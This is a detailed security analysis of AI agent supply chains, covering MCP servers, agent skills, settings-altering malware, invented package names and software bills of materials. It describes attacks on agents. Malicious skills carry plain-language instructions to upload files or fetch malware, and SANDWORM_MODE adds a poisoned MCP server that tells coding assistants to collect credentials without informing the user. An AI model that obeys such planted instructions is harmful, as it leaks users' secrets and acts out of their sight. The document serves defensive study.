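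Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the SDK doesn't try to protect the host from a malicious local server because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy adds that stdio is not a sandbox and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves.

That answer is convincing when the user has chosen the server. The function exists to start a program, and checking the command wouldn't make the program safe. The answer is less convincing for the attacks OX demonstrated, in which a stranger chose the command. The application that let the stranger do so is mainly at fault, but the same mistake in so many products suggests that the SDKs make it easy to make. OX also lists five products in which other researchers independently reported similar flaws in 2025 and 2026.

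OX's proposal to allow only certain commands looks weaker given its own results. Two products, Upsonic and Flowise, already had such restrictions, and OX got past both because some of the allowed programs can start other programs. Allowing only complete commands declared in advance would be stricter. Either change would take time to reach users because each application would have to adopt the new SDK, so OX's claim that it would "instantly" protect millions is too strong. Anthropic could also no longer decide on such a change alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the previous December.

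OX's largest numbers are a poor measure of how many machines were at risk. The 150 million figure counts downloads. OX also found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but the part of the SDK that starts commands belongs to the host, and an ordinary MCP server never uses it. Smimite checked their own MCP server after reading OX's work and concluded in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the technical finding was narrower than its headline. The list of products in which OX ran commands is much stronger evidence than the totals.

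### Do nine of eleven marketplaces accept anything?

OX Security submitted a test server to eleven MCP marketplaces and reports that nine accepted it. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that there was no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission. OX's summary doesn't explain what happened at the remaining marketplace or list the eleven, so readers can't repeat the test from it.

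The general finding is still credible because other evidence supports it. SmartLoader got its fake Oura server onto MCP Market, and Island found hundreds of catalogue entries for malicious repositories. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), an academic study of hosts, registries and servers, found that registries had no process for vetting submissions, which left attackers many ways to hijack servers. This evidence makes it likely that weak vetting was normal in late 2025 and early 2026, but it doesn't establish that the share was nine in eleven then or that it still is.

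Whether users install a fake server also matters more than whether a catalogue accepts it. An accepted server may attract nobody if it sits at the bottom of a list of thousands, but could do a lot of damage if it tops the search results for a popular service. OX's test rightly didn't measure installations, because that would have meant letting strangers install the server.

Registries with stricter vetting seem to offer far fewer servers. UpGuard counted about 57 in GitHub's registry, more than 3,500 on Smithery, where 92% were unverified, and more than 16,500 on MCP.so, which is unmoderated. A small team can examine 57 servers by hand. Developers who need a server that GitHub doesn't list will look in the larger catalogues, which UpGuard says they search first.

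### What the official registry checks

The MCP project runs the MCP Registry, which is separate from the GitHub registry that UpGuard and OX both call official. The MCP Registry launched as a preview in September 2025. It describes servers and links to their packages, which remain on npm, PyPI and similar services. Other catalogues can reuse its entries.

The MCP Registry checks that publishers control the names they use. A developer must log in to a GitHub account to publish under a name based on it, or prove control of a web domain to publish under a name based on that domain. The package must also contain the server's registered name, which stops people from claiming someone else's package.

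These checks make impersonation harder. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have listed it under a name based on Postmark's domain, but could have used a personal GitHub name and left users to notice the difference. The checks also would not have stopped version 1.0.16, because it came from the same publisher as the earlier versions.

The registry relies on package registries, the catalogues that reuse its data, and finally users to judge whether code is safe. The operator of a remote server can also change what the server does after its name has been verified. The Model Context Protocol project has assigned server identity and provenance to working groups, so these checks may become stricter.

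### What the measurements can show

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) found at least one weakness in 191 (86%) of 222 public GitHub repositories containing MCP servers written in Python. They used CodeQL and Joern to search the source code for known kinds of weakness, and also ran Cisco's MCP scanner on some of the repositories. They then used a language model to help sort the results into standard categories.

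Each repository's risk score combines the number of findings with general ratings of how likely and how harmful attacks on each kind of weakness found are. Most repositories scored as high or very high risk, but the ratings apply to categories of weakness and can't fully account for how a particular server is used. For example, a flaw that lets a caller read any file is serious in a remote server shared by many companies, but it may give an attacker nothing new in a local server that is supposed to read all the user's files.

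The share of servers that an attacker could break into may therefore be higher or lower than 86%. Automated analysis can flag code that is harmless in context, for example because another part of the program has already checked the input. It can also miss flaws that don't match a known pattern or that appear only when several components run together. A count of repositories also gives an abandoned project the same weight as a server with a million users. Kumar and colleagues' result is good evidence that weak code is common in open-source Python servers, but weaker evidence about the servers that most people run.

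This kind of scanning is also poorly suited to detecting malicious servers. The line added to postmark-mcp was valid code for sending an email to one more recipient, which a mail server is supposed to be able to do. Koi caught it by noticing that the package's behaviour had changed between versions. Koi sells this kind of detection and has an interest in saying that other tools would have missed the line, but the claim is plausible here. Outsiders can't run either check on a remote server's code unless the operator publishes it, and even then they can't be certain that the operator runs the published code.

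Acharya and Gupta summarise Stein's study of how much agents can do through MCP. The study covered 177,436 tools in public server repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of tools that change something outside the agent, such as by sending a message or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

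Stein's figures measure access, and being able to edit files doesn't make a tool faulty. But they do mean that a compromised server in 2026 was more likely than one in 2024 to be able to make changes as well as read data. The concentration in software development increases the potential harm, because developers' machines often hold the credentials used to publish packages that other people's software depends on.

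## What risks come from skills, settings and packages that agents install?

The support agent's lock file fixes the versions of its thirteen packages, but it doesn't cover a skill that an employee adds a month later, a tool server that another program writes into the agent's settings, or a package that the agent installs during a task. Any of these can enter the stack without a developer reviewing it, and they often get the same access as the software the developers tested.

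### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. When a description seems relevant to a task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the command-line versions of Codex and Gemini also support them.

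An attacker can put the harmful part of a skill in a script or in the instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent already has a tool that can upload files.

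Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent that uses it. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to. Sandboxing the agent's scripts would not prevent this.

### Why malware scanners miss plain-language instructions

Antivirus programs mostly compare files with known malware or look for suspicious code. An instruction to upload a file doesn't fit either category, and a legitimate backup skill might contain the same instruction. A scanner therefore has to determine what the skill is for and whether uploading the file serves that purpose.

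When OpenClaw began sending the skills on ClawHub, its marketplace, to the scanning service VirusTotal, it warned that malicious instructions in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature". VirusTotal therefore also uses a language model to analyze each skill. ClawHub blocks skills that the model classifies as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans all skills daily.

Most skills give a code scanner little to examine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026, and only about 10% included code files. The study compared VirusTotal with two other scanners: one searches for suspicious patterns, and the other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, analyses what the instructions ask an agent to do. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one, and just 468 had flags from all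 three.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute the scanners' disagreement to differences in what they inspect. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills judged merely suspicious. But these final judgements came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they cannot show which scanner was right. They may also undercount attacks that use only instructions, if the model was more likely to call a skill malicious when an antivirus program had already done so.

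### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub within weeks of its launch. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious software packages, recorded 28 published between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Koi (2026) then examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a campaign it named ClawHavoc. The two counts overlap, since both reports describe malware that used the same server.

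Many of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's own program. Their instructions listed another program as a prerequisite. That program was malware that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the skills contained only directions to the malware, a scan of their files could find nothing harmful.

Attackers elsewhere also often used plain language to deliver ordinary malware. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful features in the malicious skills they studied. Of these features, 84% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in executable code. The most common kind was an instruction or script that fetched code from somewhere else and ran it.

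By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Unit 42 cites a higher early estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Koi gave ClawHub its list so the marketplace could remove the malicious skills, but Koi did not report how many people had installed them.

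### How common are malicious skills?

Larger surveys have found a much lower share of malicious skills than the early ClawHub audits did. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in January 2026. Automated checks flagged 4,287 for suspicious code or instructions. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then reviewed each of those and confirmed 157 as malicious. More than half of the malicious skills came from one attacker. The catalogues removed all 157.

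That count could be too low, because each skill had only 60 seconds to show malicious behavior. The researchers examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of that sample to be attacks they had missed, which suggests they missed about 80 in total. But some of the 157 may not have been malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked them in a study published in November and confirmed only 95. They classed 34 as benign and left out the other 28, which were either risky but not malicious or unclear in purpose.

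*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a search of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Reviewers checked a sample of the skills that an automated detector had flagged and found 82 that hid an attack behind a legitimate-looking function. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. The number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during that time, though the number of published skills was also growing fast.

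| Survey | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 | 157, or 95 after rechecking | 0.16% or 0.10% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206, by automated verdict | 0.31% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | At least 82 | At least 0.06% |
| Palmer, on ESET's figures | 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

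Koi found such a high share partly because it examined a small marketplace just after attackers had flooded it. The other surveys found shares ranging from roughly one skill in several hundred to one in 1,600. They used different definitions and mostly counted what their detectors could find, so the differences between them don't show a trend.

Much larger figures usually count suspicious skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 as potentially risky, but Liu and colleagues note that the method could not separate malice from developers' mistakes. The marketplaces' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

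Many of those warnings are probably false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers and reports that a scan flagged critical problems in 11 of them. Eight of the 11 declared that they needed a credential. The maintainers had already found that such skills repeatedly trigger false alarms, because a skill that reads its own key and contacts its own service can look like one that steals keys. The paper also cites a survey in which checking flagged skills against their code repositories cleared most of them.

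Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on more than 1,100 skills labelled malicious or benign. The best of the scanners that marketplaces use missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. In a marketplace with 100,000 skills, 100 of them malicious (roughly the share in Liu and colleagues' sample after the recheck), a scanner with those error rates would catch about 95 malicious skills and flag about 17,800 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 190 would be right. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them. Error rates may differ in real marketplaces, because the test included many artificial skills.

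### Clean skills that turned malicious

In July 2026 an attacker gave a set of skills time to become popular before making them malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copy's skills, initially identical to the genuine ones, appeared on 5 July on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel.

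On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run malware, which searched the machine for credentials. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a person who read only those would have missed the attack. An agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The skills ranked among the most popular on skills.sh on 11 July and again later that month. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

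The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Security companies have spent years building systems to check new PyPI packages, and the skill marketplace evidently had no checks that worked as quickly.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads of the skills in its headline. This figure adds up the install counters that skills.sh displayed for the whole family. One person could be counted several times by installing several of the skills or reinstalling one, and the counters started while the skills were still harmless. Several skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, which is consistent with the total counting a single group of about 300,000 installs roughly six times,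 though Zenity does not claim this. Installing a skill also did not necessarily lead an agent to open the setup guide. Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that someone had reserved, presumably for later attacks. As with postmark-mcp, people who had already installed the skills had to remove them themselves.

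A scan at publication cannot catch later changes to a skill or to a web page it relies on. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) reports that a security company's harmless test skill, which relied on such a page, passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners in June. It reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. Like the MCP marketplaces, skill marketplaces have often let strangers publish with little checking. ClawHub may start signing skills, but a valid signature would not prove that a skill is safe. Malicious releases of the TanStack JavaScript libraries, for example, carried valid provenance in May 2026.

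### Malware that changes an agent's settings

A coding agent keeps its settings in ordinary files on the user's machine. These files list the MCP servers to start and may specify which commands the agent can run without asking. Any program with the user's privileges can normally edit them. A malicious package can therefore change what an agent does even if the agent never uses that package.

In February 2026, malware called SANDWORM_MODE stole credentials, including keys for nine language model providers, and used stolen npm and GitHub accounts to spread. The security company Socket found it in at least 19 npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. Some of the packages had names that resembled those of popular tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw.

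It also installed a malicious MCP server and added it to the settings of the coding assistants on the machine. Raj (2026) confirmed this in *SANDWORM_MODE*, a separate analysis for Endor Labs. The server gave the assistants instructions to collect passwords and access keys without telling the user. Researchers had already demonstrated this technique, called tool poisoning, with MCP servers, but in this case the user had never chosen to connect the server.

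npm has removed the packages, but that doesn't repair a machine that installed one. Suppose a developer installs a misspelled package on Monday and uninstalls it on Friday. npm deletes the package's own folder. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) explains that the malware put its server in a separate hidden folder, and the instruction to start that server is in the assistant's settings. When the developer opens the assistant the following week, it starts the server as usual. A list of the project's dependencies would show nothing wrong.

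The malware made a similar change to Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Every project the developer later created or copied on that machine would contain some of the malicious code.

To clean such a machine, the owner has to check the settings of every assistant on it. Published lists of the targeted assistants differ. CrowdStrike names Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf, while SecurityWeek names Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf.

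Security software had trouble recognising the attack because coding assistants also edit settings, start programs and publish code. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, investigated 14 of the malware's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. The malware also waited two to four days on developers' machines before running its main part, which made it harder to trace the damage to the package that caused it.

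Earlier malware had used coding assistants without reconfiguring them. Badlani and Bansal describe an August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software, in which the malware used AI assistants already on the machine to search for secrets. SANDWORM_MODE changed the assistants' settings, which gave the attacker a way to keep using them afterwards. CrowdStrike does not report how many machines were affected or whether any assistant handed over a secret.

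### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an agent tries to install one, the installer normally reports an error. But if an attacker has registered the invented name and published malware under it, the agent installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

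Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of packages they named that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Commercial models had improved little since 2024, while the best open models had largely caught up, judging by DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested. Newer models may do better, and so may agents that can look up a package before installing it, which Churilov did not test.

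Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported in code under another, and the original version of Churilov's study counted some of the import names as invented. The revised version corrects this and checks every name against the live registries, which lowered each model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of them.

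Checking that a package exists is not enough to protect an agent. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that people run on their own computers, partly with prompts designed to make them fail. Half of the names these models made up already belonged to low-quality or look-alike packages on PyPI. Churilov's rates leave out such cases, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model answered. The share of unsafe recommendations may therefore be higher than 5%.

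### Have attackers used invented names?

At least one attacker has published malware under a package name that a model had invented. Churilov found that people registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and npm removed one of those packages for containing malware. The study does not establish whether the attacker chose that name because models invent it, or whether any agent installed the package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the other packages, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them.

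Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was public by mistake from April to November. Only one of them was among the 25, a rate of about 1%, the same as for the unpublished names. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware and that the registries had already removed. npm has taken over 13 of these package names, which should stop another attacker from using them.

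Harmless tests show that people and agents act on invented package names. Aikido describes a researcher who registered the invented name huggingface-cli, which got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its projects. In January 2026, an Aikido researcher registered react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names. The name had spread through public AI projects without anyone planting it, and real agents were trying to run the package.

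The PhantomRaven campaign is harder to classify. SC Media reports that 88 malicious npm packages from the campaign, published between November 2025 and February 2026, imitated established projects such as Babel. A person could pick one of those names by mistake as easily as a model could, so the names are weak evidence of slopsquatting.

### Real packages that agents choose

Agents can also choose an unsafe version of a real package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examines 117,062 changes to dependencies in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, because the nearest safe release was a new major version in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people.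 Moving to a new major version may require changes to the project's own code.

The comparison does not prove that agents are more careless than people, because the two groups may have worked on different kinds of projects and tasks. Agents also rarely add new dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added one, and 75% of those pull requests specified a version.

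Both studies cover changes that an agent submitted for review, when someone could still reject a bad package. When an agent installs a package on a developer's machine during a task, it may run the package's code before anyone sees the package's name. If the final pull request doesn't use that package, the reviewer may never learn that the agent installed it.

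## What would an SBOM reveal about an agent stack?

When a company learns that a release is malicious, it has to find out where the release ran. An SBOM is supposed to make this quick, because the company can search a list of components instead of inspecting every machine. The search works for components that were in the agent when somebody made the list, but it can miss anything the agent loaded later, such as a package it installed during a task.

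### What an SBOM contains

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set the first official minimum for what an SBOM should contain. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) describes an SBOM as "a formal record containing the details and supply chain relationships" of the components used to build software. Five of the seven minimum fields describe a component: its supplier, name, version, other identifiers, and the software that includes it. The other two record who made the SBOM and when.

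CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partners and published on 29 July 2026, replaces that list with 17 fields. The additions include a hash of each component, its licence, and the "generation context", meaning whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. This timing affects how much detail the SBOM can include. From the support agent's source files alone, a tool could determine only that the agent accepts url-parser 2.4 or later. After the build, it could record the installed version, 2.4.7.

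The 2021 minimum covered only top-level dependencies, while the new one also covers transitive ones. For the support agent, this raises the number of listed packages from three to thirteen. CISA wants a recipient to be able to conclude that a component missing from the SBOM is also missing from the software. SBOM authors should state explicitly when they don't know something or are withholding it.

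Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP. Both can identify a component by a package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0`, which combines the registry, name and version. Both also have extensions for describing AI models and their training data.

### What the law requires

Neither US document creates a legal duty. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that a White House budget office memorandum of 23 January 2026 allows federal agencies to write SBOM requests into their contracts but doesn't require it. Agencies that make such requests for cloud platforms should ask for an SBOM of the live production environment, which could include components added after the build. Techzine's *When is an SBOM not an SBOM* says the US government has relaxed its earlier push for SBOMs.

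The EU is stricter. From 11 December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM only has to list the top-level dependencies, so it could satisfy the law and still leave out url-parser. The Act covers products that companies put on the market, so it would probably not apply to a support agent that a company builds only for its own staff.

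In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", which are also voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in its note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following them could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

### Searching for one bad release

Suppose the company packs the support agent's gateway and orchestrator into one container image. It builds image 86 on 14 October 2026 and image 87 at 12:15 UTC on 21 October, while the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 is on PyPI. The company has not pinned LiteLLM, so image 87 includes the malware. A tool then produces an SBOM. The version shown here omits hashes, licences and most of the dependencies.

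```
SBOM for support-agent, image 87
Generated after build, 21 October 2026, 12:15 UTC

Component      Version    Identifier                      Needed by
litellm        1.107.0    pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0        support-agent
orchestrator   4.2.0      pkg:pypi/orchestrator@4.2.0     support-agent
http-client    3.1.4      pkg:pypi/http-client@3.1.4      litellm, orchestrator
```

The MCP server for the ticket system is not in the image. A command in the host's settings downloads the newest version of the server and its dependencies each time the agent starts. In this example, the server also uses LiteLLM as a wrapper.

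That afternoon the security team searches its SBOMs for LiteLLM 1.107.0. The first row matches, so the team knows image 87 is affected. The SBOM doesn't list machines, so the team also needs its deployment records to find out where each image ran.

| Machine | Image | Agent last started | LiteLLM in the image's SBOM | LiteLLM that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | 21 October, 12:40 | 1.107.0 | 1.107.0 |
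| B | 86 | 14 October | Earlier version | Earlier version |
| C | 86 | 21 October, 12:30 | Earlier version | Earlier version and 1.107.0 |

The search finds machine A and correctly clears machine B, but it wrongly clears machine C. When C restarted at 12:30, the ticket server pulled in the malicious release. The SBOM for image 86 correctly lists what is in the image, but it has no row for the ticket server or its dependencies.

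The search also misses the build server, which installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 while making image 87 and probably ran the malware too. A laptop on which a developer tried the new release may have no SBOM, so the search could miss it as well.

CISA allows an SBOM to include security-relevant configuration files. If this one had listed the host's settings, the team would have had a reason to look more closely at machine C, although the settings don't record which version the command fetched. An SBOM made on C while the agent was running could have shown that version, but after another restart C would have downloaded a clean one, and the same scan might have found nothing.

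### Finding malware and stopping it

Even an incomplete SBOM saves time. When Microsoft's ONNX Runtime repositories disappeared in November, a team with good SBOMs could have checked within minutes whether another AI tool had installed ONNX Runtime as a transitive dependency.

But an SBOM doesn't stop anyone from installing a malicious release. In the example, the tool lists LiteLLM 1.107.0 only after the installer has downloaded it. The company could compare each new SBOM with a list of known malicious releases and refuse to deploy any image that contains one. Image 87 would have passed this check at 12:15, because even the LiteLLM team did not discover the attack until shortly before 13:00. If the company had waited until 14:00 to deploy, the check might have kept the image off machine A, but the malware would already have run on the build server.

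The SBOM also doesn't help the team decide which credentials to replace, because it lists the gateway's software but not the provider keys the gateway held.

### How accurate are SBOM tools?

One of the 2021 minimum elements for SBOMs was that recipients should tolerate mistakes. CISA has replaced that element, saying tools have improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but the published measurements of accuracy are less encouraging.

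Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular GitHub projects written in C/C++, Java or Python. They repeated the test a year later with the October 2025 versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, the tools' average agreement on which packages a project contained ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The main problems remained in the second round, and the tools' new versions often produced different results from their old ones. The tools identified licences correctly less than 20% of the time.

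Low agreement doesn't show which tool is wrong. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) notes that researchers have had no agreed baseline for which components an SBOM should document. One tool might include packages that only a project's tests use, while another leaves them out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes differences between tools to ambiguities in the specifications. For a team searching for a bad release, though, a missing entry causes the same trouble whether the tool made a mistake or followed a different definition.

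Tools do much better when they work from a lock file. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two popular tools, Trivy and Syft, on 2,414 open-source repositories and got accurate and consistent SBOMs from lock files. The study took the correct answers from the same lock files, so its result shows that the tools can read a lock file but doesn't show whether the file matches what is running.

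That distinction matters for projects without a lock file, for which Zhou and colleagues generated one. A new lock file records what the installer would choose today. If the support agent's developers had made their first lock file on Wednesday, after the registry removed url-parser 2.4.7, it would have listed a clean version while Tuesday's build was still running the malware. Python projects often lack a lock file, so many could have this problem.

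An accurate SBOM can still lead to false alarms. When Zhou and colleagues ran vulnerability scanners on their SBOMs and checked a small sample of the results by hand, 92.0% of the reported vulnerabilities were false alarms, mostly because the application never used the vulnerable code. Analysing which functions the application called removed 61.9% of the false alarms. But a team can't safely dismiss a malicious release just because its application never calls the package, since the LiteLLM malware ran even in programs that never called LiteLLM.

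SBOM tools can also be a source of risk. Trivy is the scanner that attackers used to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March.

### Can an agent's SBOM ever be complete?

*SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents' supply chains, argues that the traditional model doesn't fit agents. Ordinary software has a finite set of dependencies, which developers settle when they build or deploy it. An agent chooses some of its dependencies through its own reasoning while it runs, so nobody can list them all in advance. The survey calls the resulting supply chain "open-ended, non-enumerable, and environment-dependent".

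This is a good argument against relying on a list made at build time, but it combines problems that have different solutions.

It is hard to predict which packages and local MCP servers an agent will load, but fairly easy to record them, because each is a set of files with a name, a version and a hash that a monitor can note at load time. Ordinary software also has dependencies that appear only when a program runs. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that current bills of materials rely almost entirely on static declarations and miss these dependencies. *Classport* (2025) describes a way to identify a Java program's dependencies while it runs, tested on six real projects. Such tools matter more for agents because agents load new code more often than ordinary software does.

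Remote services are harder to document in an SBOM because a company can record a remote MCP server's address and the date the agent used it, but not the code behind it. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that exchanging a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, and suggests that operators could provide snapshots automatically. Customers would still have to trust that the snapshot matches the code that handled their requests.

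Prompts, skills and tool descriptions can change an agent's behaviour without any change to its packages. A company can record a hash of each text, as it would with code. But *SOK* also treats the data an agent reads as part of its supply chain. On that definition, every customer's invoice would belong in the support agent's SBOM, because one of them might contain a prompt injection. This seems too broad for a useful inventory. A web browser also reads text from millions of strangers, and nobody lists those pages as its components. The agent's logs are a better place to record what it read.

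If an agent can install anything, no one can list in advance all the software it will use. A company could get much closer to a complete list by allowing only approved packages and servers. It could also keep a nearly complete record of the code that runs on its own machines, if it logs that code at the time.

### Bills of materials for AI agents

Even a complete list of components would not show what the agent is allowed to do with them. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that an inventory may show that an agent uses a browser library but not whether it can send an email without approval.

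An AI system's SBOM, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes it, could reveal part of an agent stack. It has seven categories of information, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls and performance. The entries for the whole system can include the external services it contacts, and those for infrastructure can include frameworks and tools, so a thorough author would list the ticket server. The working group considered adding a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which could help people judge the damage from a compromise, but decided against it, noting that jurisdictions may handle this differently.

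Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that adds prompts, model weights and MCP servers to what an SBOM lists. Chu has published a template and a program that checks whether a file follows it. The program comes with 12 small software tests, which can find mistakes in the program but can't show whether the format would help during an attack. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that an agent's bill of materials should also record how its parts connect, including which agents can call which tools, what each tool can reach, and which checks protect high-impact actions.

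*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) comes closest to a solution for machine C. One software component reconstructs the environment in which a program started, another tracks how its dependencies change during the run, and a third assesses whether known vulnerabilities are exploitable in that environment. This design could record the ticket server when it was added. The tracking software would itself need protection, because malware with enough privileges on the same machine could interfere with it.

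Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to be used alongside an ordinary SBOM. It records an agent's tools, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs, and how far it can act alone. They applied it to 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, CrewAI and OpenHands. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The agents also scored poorly on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, with coding agents averaging 34.6 out of 100.

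To test whether a reviewer would notice a dangerous change, Dutta and Moharir altered the records 33 times, for example by adding a tool or removing an approval rule. Their program detected and correctly classified all 33 changes. This was an easy test, because each change was written in the fields that the program compares. If an attacker gave an agent a new tool and nobody updated the record, the program would find no difference. It would have missed the malicious MCP server that SANDWORM_MODE added to developers' settings, unless software rebuilt the record from those settings.

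The AgentRiskBOM paper reports that AgentRiskBOM exposes 100% of the relevant risk categories, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. But the people who designed it also chose the categories and the fields each one needed, so the comparison mostly confirms that they included the fields they considered important.

### Recording what a tool tells the agent

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes the Semantic MCP-BOM, a bill of materials for MCP servers that records each tool's description and accepted inputs as well as the server's software. Labels mark the inputs that could do harm, such as the recipient of an email, and show whether a tool supplies sensitive data, sends data out, or both. The record also covers the server's protections, including input checks, lists of permitted destinations, and logs.

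For the ticket server in the example, part of the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_update` |
| Description given to the agent | "Emails a ticket update to a customer" |
| High-risk input | Recipient's address |
| Role | Sends data outside the company |
| Server-side check | None |
| Log of recipients | None |

An ordinary SBOM would list the server's name and version. A reviewer could also see from the Semantic MCP-BOM that a prompt injection might make an agent email a customer's data to anyone, with no log of where it went.

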